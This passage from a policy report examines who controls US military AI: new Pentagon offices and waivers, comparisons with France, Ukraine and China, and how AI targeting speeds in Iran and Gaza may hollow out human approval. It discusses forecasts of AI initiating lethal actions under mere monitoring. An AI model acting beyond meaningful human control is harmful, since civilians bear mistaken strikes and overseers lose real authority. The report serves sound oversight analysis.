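The written record and outside oversight are the weakest points. The manager sends the Deputy monthly updates, and contracts and budgets also create records, but the manager decides which information about these weapons is secret. Other Pentagon leaders must coordinate with the manager before they discuss the programmes with Congress, though the memo does not require them to get the manager's permission.

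Suppose a drone's sensors fail in dust. The manager may have set the safety standard, overseen the trial and approved mass production, and can then classify the results. A general who wants to warn Congress has to notify the manager's office first. Each of these powers is ordinary and necessary, but a person who holds all of them has unusual control over the evidence of his own mistakes. Federal law requires independent operational testing before full production mainly for the largest programmes, and Hegseth left most of those outside the manager's portfolio.

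### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Hegseth announced on 30 September doesn't exist yet. Its target date is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, the Project Agincourt team is preparing it under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The announcement was mostly about speeding up purchases by pairing troops with engineers and moving money closer to front-line units.

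Sources disagree about whether the Autonomous Warfare Command needs approval from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), argues that the President can create one under section 161 of Title 10 and notify Congress within 60 days. The briefing seems right, since that section gives the President the power, and Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. But Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities" over budgets and purchases, and those may well require a new law.

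Once the command exists, its commander would report directly to the Defense Secretary, like every other combatant commander. For now the line is shorter, with West and Strasiser reporting straight to Hegseth on Project Agincourt. West also runs the unmanned-systems manager's office, which answers to the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth chose both men, whereas a four-star commander would need the Senate's consent.

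Hegseth wants to move power from an office under a political appointee to a uniformed commander. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* quotes him as saying that civilian leaders can provide urgency but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". This should appeal to people who want commanders to decide within political limits, but those who want ministers to set the rules may ask which civilian will supervise the purchases.

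Special Operations Command is the obvious model. Congress created it by law in the 1980s and gave it its own budget. Congress later put a civilian assistant secretary into its administrative chain, and could do the same here. The law's rule on who runs missions is also important for direct control. The commander for a region normally runs any special operation there unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise, and either can tell Special Operations Command to run a selected mission itself.

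If Congress copied this rule, the Autonomous Warfare Command would usually supply drones and trained crews to other commanders. A president could still assign it a particular mission, such as the depot strike, and the regional commander and his lawyers would then lose their part in it. The new command would have its own lawyers, but perhaps none who knew the valley or the local rules. In October it was still unclear how the Pentagon meant to structure the command, so Congress would do well to settle the question in the statute.

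Congress may not pass a law on AUTOWARCOM soon. According to Greenberg Traurig, section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but with narrower powers to buy weapons. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has shown signs of doubt.

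The new autonomous command's start-up funding is also uncertain because it depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). A Russian article, Newsinfo.ru's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, puts the sum at $54.6 billion. By late November the bill was close to a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

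In a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can only delegate powers he already has, so he couldn't give the command its own appropriation. But he could widen or withdraw the delegation without a vote in Congress, so the limits on the command would depend on his memos.

The Senate can still exert strong control through the appointment. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senators from the opposing party will therefore probably question the nominee, and before they vote they can ask who may approve an autonomous attack.

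### The Barrier Removal Board

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) published an AI strategy, signed by Hegseth, that treats delay as the main danger. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't quite do what its users intend. The strategy lists testing, certification, contracting and permission to run software on military networks among the areas where "blockers" cause delays.

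It tells the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, to hold a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles upwards. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account, indicates that the referred obstacles go to the Deputy Secretary.

Most American rules on military AI are non-statutory requirements, meaning that Congress hasn't put them into law. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is one. Another is the Pentagon's practice of having lawyers review each new weapon, since the United States hasn't joined the treaty that requires such reviews. The strategy neither singles out these two requirements for waiver nor exempts them, and nothing public shows that the board has waived either. A waiver couldn't make an unlawful attack lawful, but it could remove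 the check that would have shown the attack was unlawful.

A conflict between testing and deployment deadlines seems almost certain to reach the board. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. If a proper trial of a targeting model takes 75 days, the testers must either shorten it by more than half or miss the deadline. If suppliers also release a new model every two months, the replacement will arrive before the trial is over. Michael's board could waive the rest of the trial.

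Defenders can reply that many rules should be dropped. A security procedure written for software that changes once a year may keep troops on a faulty version when a repaired one is available. Someone also has to decide to grant a waiver, whereas it may be impossible to identify who ended a project that failed after two years in committee. This second argument is good, but it depends on the board recording who waived what and why. The strategy doesn't require the board to keep that record or report it to Congress.

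Congress now requires notice of waivers under the autonomous weapons directive, which closes part of the gap. That requirement wouldn't normally cover a waived security check or a shortened trial of a decision-support system. The board could fix this with little effort by sending the defence committees a monthly list of its waivers.

Officials who object have little protection. For instance, an office that denies the Pentagon AI office's request for data must justify the denial to Michael within seven days, and he can overrule it or take it to the Deputy. Michael chairs the board and also supervises the AI office whose requests he is judging. Releasing data to cleared users must still follow security rules.

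### The AI office's move below the Deputy Secretary

The office that makes these requests used to rank higher in the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Pentagon set up an AI centre under its Chief Information Officer in 2018. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a replacement, headed by a Chief Digital and AI Officer who reported directly to her. On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved that officer under Michael's post, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion".

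This change added a level between a political leader and the AI office, making the reporting line less direct. Feinberg argued that it would connect research with deployment and deliver AI sooner. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the AI centre, thought it signalled to the forces that AI was no longer a priority.

Ten months later Hegseth put the unmanned-systems manager directly under Feinberg, also for speed. Both moves could make sense, because the Pentagon might need a powerful integrator for drones and a closer link to researchers for AI models. But if leaders can cite speed as a reason both to shorten and to lengthen a reporting line, they need evidence of how long the work took before and after each change.

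The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask its auditors to compare reporting structures, or choose one by law. Choosing one by law does little if nobody enforces it. Congress tried this in the defence act for 2024, which directed that the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, report to the Secretary "without intervening authority". Breaking Defense reports that Michael took control of the unit in August 2025 and that Hegseth's January reorganisation kept it under his "overall supervision". Unless Congress has since changed the law, this arrangement is hard to reconcile with its wording.

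On the five questions, the move changed less than its critics or supporters suggested. The office kept its lawyers, records and duties to Congress, but Michael became more powerful because he now supervises the AI office, runs the Barrier Removal Board and sits on the unmanned-systems manager's board. He also has a channel to the White House.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Michael. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The task force's name follows an executive order of 29 September that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits.

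Of the five American arrangements, the Super Intelligence Force is the closest to the President and appears to have the least power. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump's social media announcement, which gives the Force the job of coordinating federal efforts and keeping America in the lead. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could use existing powers to respond better.

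None of this gives Clayton authority over troops or weapons. The Director of National Intelligence isn't in the military chain of command, and there is no public evidence that the Force can task a military AI system. But the Force could still become a route for policy proposals. For example, if Michael wanted to loosen the rules on autonomous weapons and Hegseth was reluctant, Michael could take the proposal to the White House as a leader of the Force.

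The results of the test are mixed. A public announcement states the Force's purpose, but not how it makes decisions or who must give it legal advice. The Force's four named leaders hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so congressional committees can call them as witnesses. Wiles doesn't hold such a post, and White House advisers of both parties have often refused to testify. By law, presidential records should be preserved, but the public normally can't request them until at least five years after a president leaves office.

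### France's defence AI agency

France also has a defence AI agency, AMIAD, that reports directly to the Minister of the Armed Forces. It began work in 2024, and it develops AI for the services and coordinates their projects. The government planned to spend about €300 million a year on it. The ministry created it for reasons much like Hegseth's: it wanted one office that could move faster than its separate branches.

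The Chief of the Defence Staff, not the agency, commands operations, under the President and the government. A minister can change the software in next year's drones by calling the agency's director, but has to go through the military command to have anyone fire them. A published order created the agency, Parliament votes on its budget, and state auditors can inspect it. A separate ethics committee advises the minister. In 2021 it opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some autonomy under human command.

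France is weaker at overseeing orders to use force. The government must inform Parliament within three days of sending troops into action abroad, but needs a vote only if the operation lasts more than four months. A short campaign with autonomous drones could end before a vote was required. This gap comes from the constitution and would exist even if the AI agency reported to somebody else.

### Ukraine's points for verified hits

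In Ukraine, the government influences combat without giving orders. The digital ministry developed a scheme in which drone units upload video of their hits to a military system. Officials verify the video and award points, which the units spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth about 40 points. The reward for killing a Russian soldier rose from 2 points to 6, and later to 12, while capturing one with the help of a drone earned far more.

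Whoever sets these values can change what crews look for. Suppose that a crew has a 40% chance of hitting a soldier with each drone and a 20% chance of hitting a supply truck, and that a truck earns 6 points. These chances and the truck's value are invented. When a soldier is worth 2 points, the crew can expect

0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points for each drone it sends after soldiers

0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points for each drone it sends after trucks

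so it hunts trucks. If the value of a soldier rises to 6, the expected reward becomes 2.4 points and the crew has a reason to hunt soldiers, although no commander has told it to.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said in 2025 that the number of soldiers killed doubled in the month after that value rose from 2 to 6. The number of units in the scheme and the intensity of the fighting were also changing, so his figures don't isolate the effect of the higher value. He also had an interest in the scheme's success. Still, the values very likely had some effect, since crews badly need drones.

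According to official accounts, the government sets the point values together with the military command. The scheme therefore steers operations, but probably with the General Staff's knowledge. Brigades still get their missions through the ordinary chain of command, and a crew that left its sector to collect points would be disobeying orders. The points matter most when commanders let crews choose among several lawful targets. It is less clear who would prevail if a minister wanted to reward attacks on infantry and the generals wanted to reward attacks on trucks.

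The scheme keeps unusually good records, because each claim needs video that someone else checks. The records can still be misleading. A hit hidden by smoke may earn no points, and some soldiers have complained that units compete for credit or strike vehicles already out of action. A crew can refuse to chase points without facing a court martial, but it may then have fewer drones the next month. Parliament and the public can debate the scheme, but wartime secrecy limits what they can learn about a particular hit.

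### China's Central Military Commission

China's direct line for ordering force is set out in law. The constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for that body, which commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping has held that post since 2012 and also leads the Communist Party. The Party added this "chairman responsibility system" to its charter in 2017, and the National Defence Law now includes it too.

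In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force and put three separate forces for space, cyber operations and information systems directly under the commission. One of them, the Information Support Force, runs networks that military AI would need. The change shortens the reporting line between that infrastructure and Xi, but there is no good public evidence that he personally tasks AI systems or sets their parameters.

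Xi's orders pass through many people, because Party committees supervise military units and political commissars share authority with commanders. The main task of these committees and commissars is to ensure loyalty to the Party. Lower officers may delay an order or quietly report a problem, but no independent court or legislature protects them. On paper, the chairman answers to the National People's Congress, which the Party controls.

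By the end of January 2026, purges and investigations had reduced the active membership of China's Central Military Commission from seven in 2022 to two, Xi Jinping and one other. A general might now hesitate to tell Xi that targeting software was unreliable. Chinese law identifies the person in charge very clearly but gives nobody an independent way to remove him, so the first question in the test is not enough by itself.

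### The arrangements compared

In the table, "unclear" means that public evidence doesn't settle the answer.

| Arrangement | Law or published order | Record | Legal advice | Refusal | Outside oversight | What the line is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned-systems manager | Yes | Partly; the manager also classifies | Yes | Services can object, but the Deputy decides | Partly, through budgets and hearings | Buying and fielding |
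| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced, not yet created | Too early | Expected, as in other commands | Expected, for unlawful orders | Senate confirmation and budget | Buying now; possibly force later |
| Barrier Removal Board | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | Only for some waivers | Fielding |
| AI office after August 2025 | Yes | Ordinary department records | Yes | Appeals go up through Michael | Yes, through Congress | Policy and fielding; less direct than before |
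| Super Intelligence Force | Public announcement | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Partly, through its named leaders | Policy |
| France's AI agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary civil-service routes | Parliament and auditors | Buying and development |
| Ukraine's points | Public scheme, changing values | Yes, video of each claim | Through ordinary command | Yes, at a cost in drones | Partly, because of the war | Supply, with an effect on targeting |
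| China's commission | Yes | Unclear from outside | Unclear | Very weak | No independent body | Force and buying |

An American president who wants to order a strike still has to use the same chain of command as before, and Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, didn't change it. The strongest fears about direct command have therefore not come true, and its supporters have gained little of what they want. The more immediate problem is that a few appointees now control the purchase of AI weapons and much of the information about whether they work.

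### Speed and a single responsible person

Hegseth's best argument is that the old system was slow. In his June memo, he points out that America's adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them in large numbers. Delay matters because a drone is no use if the enemy has learned to jam it by the time it arrives, regardless of how many officials approved it.

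The second argument is that one person should answer for the results of purchasing, much as Alexander Hamilton argued for a single executive. The AI strategy calls for "single accountable leaders" on its main projects. Before 2026, if troops lacked working drones, a service could blame the Defense Innovation Unit, which could blame the testers, who could blame a late contract. Congress can now ask West to explain such a failure.

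Critics doubt that one office can do the job well. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Newsinfo.ru, notes that "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million surveillance aircraft. He expects friction because the services need such different things. The Pentagon has partly allowed for this by leaving the services important roles, and each will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). That may give troops equipment that suits them, but it also brings back some of the people who could share the blame.

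In The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, West and Strasiser promise that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems survive. This standard is sensible if someone else can check the results, but the Pentagon has cut its independent testing staff, and West's office oversees the trials of the weapons it buys.

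Under the AI strategy, future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions. A targeting program that operators accept almost without checking may well score higher on use than one that often warns them to look again, and the score may not reflect mistakes at all. Ukraine's crews respond to the points they can earn, and American programme managers will presumably respond to their funding in much the same way. If Congress wants them to care about mistaken targets, it could require the Pentagon to count those as well, and to have someone outside West's office do the counting.

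## Whether human approval is still a decision at AI speed

All four views rely on a person who decides, whether a president, a minister, a commander or an officer who handles an order on its way down. If an officer has only seconds to look at a target and no way to tell whether the software is right, he is formally responsible for the strike but has decided very little.

### The standard in Directive 3000.09

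The Pentagon's main rule on the subject is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. For example, sailors don't have time to inspect each missile approaching their ship before a gun shoots it down, but commanders usually have time to review a strike on a house.

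The directive distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the weapon may steer itself there. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human action after activation. People often describe these as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep their basic structure.

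An essay in War on the Rocks objects to the word "loop" because it implies that people continuously oversee each attack, which they don't do even with many conventional weapons. The essay places human judgment earlier, when somebody authorises force before deploying a weapon, and notes that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. This account is a fair description of the drones hunting launchers in the valley, where the commander's real decision is about the area, the hours and the amount of traffic. It is less convincing for a headquarters where an officer approves targets one by one, because each approval is supposed to add something to the earlier decisions.

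Most new autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, but semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt. Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly refusing to say which weapons had gone through it, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they were little more forthcoming by June 2026.

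The directive also leaves out decision-support software, because it covers only weapon systems. If Maven proposes a building as a target and a cruise missile hits it, the directive covers the missile but not Maven. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) considers the spread of AI into this wider set of military tasks more urgent than autonomous weapons themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but officials would have to decide where the chain begins, since a program that sorts satellite images may serve mapmakers as well as targeters.

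Some rules do apply to decision support. According to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI use also call for "appropriate levels of judgment". But they have no equivalent of the directive's senior review.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June required the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

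There is no public evidence that the Pentagon issued the update, so people outside the government can't tell what, if anything, has changed. Military Times still treated the 2023 text as the rule when it reported on a congressional hearing that September, and Blycha and colleagues had found no sign of a new version by November.

Congress might settle the wording first. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would put the human-judgment standard into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The word "appropriate" in that standard would be just as flexible in a statute. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill also deals with AI that plans attacks without human judgment, which could bring some decision support under the standard.

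Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished update to the US armed forces' targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions today. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't include any. The chapter suggests that US military planners think human approval of each action may not last, but it is a forecast and doesn't prove that American forces already work this way.

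### How a target moves through Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, was built by Palantir and combines many kinds of intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Lyngaas reports that Stanley said people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine separate systems, while Maven identifies a possible target and puts it into one workflow for military leaders to consider.

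In the depot case, the software might first mark a building in a satellite image as a probable missile store. An analyst compares the building with other intelligence and nominates it as a target. The system helps match the target with an available aircraft or missile. Under American targeting procedures, staff check the target against a list of protected sites, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice. A commander then approves or rejects the strike, and after an attack, analysts use new images to assess the damage. Maven can greatly speed up the searching, sorting and matching, but it doesn't help a person find out any faster that a building has changed its use.

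Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described in 2024 how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. About 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to accept or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

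### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The paper also cites a book on Project Maven for the claim that the program has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

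A day has 86,400 seconds, so if one officer approved 1,000 targets in that time without a break, he would have

86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

for each. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each team would have 20 times as long, or about 29 minutes. Nobody has published how many teams there were, and the 20 here are an assumption.

| Pace | One officer approves everything | 20 teams share the work |
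|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds each | 29 minutes each |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 342 a day | 4 minutes each | 84 minutes each |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds each | 6 minutes each |

The first and third rows concern targets that the system produced, not strikes that a commander approved. Officers may have rejected many of these targets or saved them for later. But Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, claimed its system could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". In military usage, prosecuting a target normally means attacking it, so the first row may not be far from the pace of real strikes.

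An average also doesn't show how staff divide their time. Militaries prepare many fixed targets, such as air bases, years before a war. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets were old ones that each needed only a five-minute check. The 20 teams have 28,800 minutes in a day, and the old targets would use 4,500, leaving about four hours for each of the 100 new ones, which is plenty for serious work. This would be the wrong way to divide the time, though, if an old target had changed since somebody first listed it.

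### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. Lyngaas reports Iranian state media's claim that all 168 were children, and Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

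American military investigators stated that US forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released their findings by the September hearing. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

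This history makes it plausible that somebody relied on old information about the base, but the public evidence doesn't prove that or show whether AI played any part. Claude and Maven helped to produce targets that day, but the school may not have been one of them. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Lyngaas reported in May that this was still unclear, and no public finding has settled it since.

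The case is relevant to human approval even if AI had no role. A person with a web browser could have found the school in minutes, so 29 minutes would have been enough time if anyone had thought to look. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. The answer depends on what the commander could see. If the screen showed a ten-year-old label and no date, he might reasonably have believed it. The people who designed the screen or failed to update the record would then bear more responsibility than he would.

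### Target generation in Gaza

Israel's military acknowledges one of the systems it used in Gaza, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year. He said that in the fighting of May 2021, a new machine produced 100 in a day, and forces attacked about half of them. His figures don't show whether the other half weren't attacked at that stage because people had found mistakes in them or only because the military lacked aircraft.

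The evidence about a second system, Lavender, is more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

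If somebody spent 20 seconds on every name on such a list, reviewing it would take

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or about five weeks of work for one person. At a 10% error rate, it would include some 3,700 people who didn't belong on it. This doesn't mean that the military bombed all of them or approved every name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Reporters haven't been able to inspect the software, and no public investigation has checked the officers' accounts against the system's records. The report is hard to dismiss because several people with inside knowledge gave similar descriptions, but they may not have known how other units worked.

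Gaza's Health Ministry had counted more than 33,000 Palestinian deaths by the time Abraham's report appeared, without separating fighters from civilians. Nobody has shown how many of them died in attacks on targets that software proposed. In 2025 the New York Times reported a more specific link between AI and one strike. Unnamed Israeli and American officials said an AI audio tool had helped find the approximate location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023 and killed him. The monitoring group Airwars counted more than 125 civilians killed. The software seems to have found the right man, and people accepted very many civilian deaths to kill him.

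### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some of the students had an automated aid that alerted them to most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to give an alert, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

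Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to targeting. They showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark and asked whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds 58% of the time in a laboratory study of 135 students and 67% of the time in an online study of 423 adults. Their accuracy fell substantially. The task was designed to make people unsure, so it probably exaggerates how often a trained analyst with a clear image would give way, although targets in war are often unclear too.

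The largest study, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could revise their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI. How competent the adviser was said to be also varied. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results.

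This pattern is a concern for a military that gives thousands of officers a short course on AI, because a little training may make them trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and didn't train anyone. Their participants were ordinary adults with no lives at stake, and a survey can't reproduce the procedures of a targeting cell.

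Professional experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots in a simulator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified each aircraft as a missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

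Accountability may help. In another experiment, in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging evidence for making officers answer for what they approve, provided they answer for accuracy and not just speed.

Kane and Chaudhry expect generative AI to worsen automation bias because it writes fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They also warn that operators who don't know how a model fails may instead stop trusting it and work around it, in which case the military would lose the speed it bought the system for.

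### Whom people blame

In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh asked Americans about military failures involving autonomous weapons. They continued to hold political and military leaders responsible, but also blamed the weapons' designers and programmers. This suggests that the public can blame more people when a machine is involved without excusing leaders, though it is much easier to say in a survey that a leader is responsible than to remove one.

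Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) gave online participants a dilemma in which a strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. More than 80% of those willing to judge the case thought it was right to launch, whichever of the three had to decide. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and did not make this distinction for the machines. The researchers think people partly excused the pilot for launching because his superiors supported it.

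An officer who reviews targets proposed by an AI system has a bad incentive to approve them. If he approves a target that turns out to be a school, he can blame the system and his superiors, but if he rejects a target that later fires on a ship, the decision looks like his alone.

Research on cars raises a different worry. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that in crashes where a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made a mistake, people blamed the driver more. Devitt fears the same outcome for operators in war. Her argument is conceptual, and Walsh's results partly contradict it, since his respondents also blamed leaders and designers. Neither Awad's study nor Walsh's closely matches the conditions of a tired officer approving hundreds of targets in one night.

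### Time, information and the power to say no

The Pentagon responds that people make every lethal decision. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. No public information about the Iran campaign contradicts the claim that a person approved each strike.

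At the September hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, witnesses doubted that this was enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She described how AI in Ukraine had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes, and argued that the person who approves a target may lack the time, information or ability to challenge it. Her argument is compatible with Hegseth's statement, which is about who approves a strike.

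Mysyshyn's conditions resemble Devitt's, under which a person deserves blame only if he understands the situation, can intervene, and is free to act on his own judgment. An officer who meets none of these conditions probably deserves neither punishment nor credit.

The time an officer needs depends on what the officer has to find out. The commission opened the hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer with 29 minutes and an undated label on a screen may be in a worse position than Ellison, who had only moments but could see the man in front of him and had the authority to stop his squad.

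The officer also needs information from outside the system. If he sees only a 94% confidence score, he can do little except agree. He needs the original image, its date, and some idea of when the software fails. Devitt describes a medical model that learned to predict serious covid partly from whether patients were lying down during their scans. Its scores would have looked sensible to a doctor who didn't know this. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the hearing, wanted more training for people who work with targeting systems, and warned that small changes in input can produce very different outputs.

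An officer also has to be able to reject a target without damaging his career. If headquarters expects 1,000 targets a day and praises the cell that clears its queue, a captain who rejects 50 will soon have to explain himself, while one who approves everything won't. Headquarters could require a short written reason for every approval of a target near homes or schools, so that approving one takes at least as much effort as rejecting it.

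None of this would correct a bad rule. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the commission that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits people have set. He also said that AI can help verify intelligence and notice changes in images. Even if nobody had checked, a program that compared every old target with recent photographs and public websites might have flagged the school in Minab.

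Rejection rates are a rough test of whether reviewers exercise judgment. A low rate alone proves little, because good software would also produce one, so analysts have to find out afterwards which targets were wrong. Suppose reviewers rejected 5 of 1,000 proposed targets, and later analysis showed that 20 were wrong. The reviewers would have caught at most a quarter of the mistakes. Feldstein questioned whether the Pentagon collects this data for its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties also record whether AI was involved.

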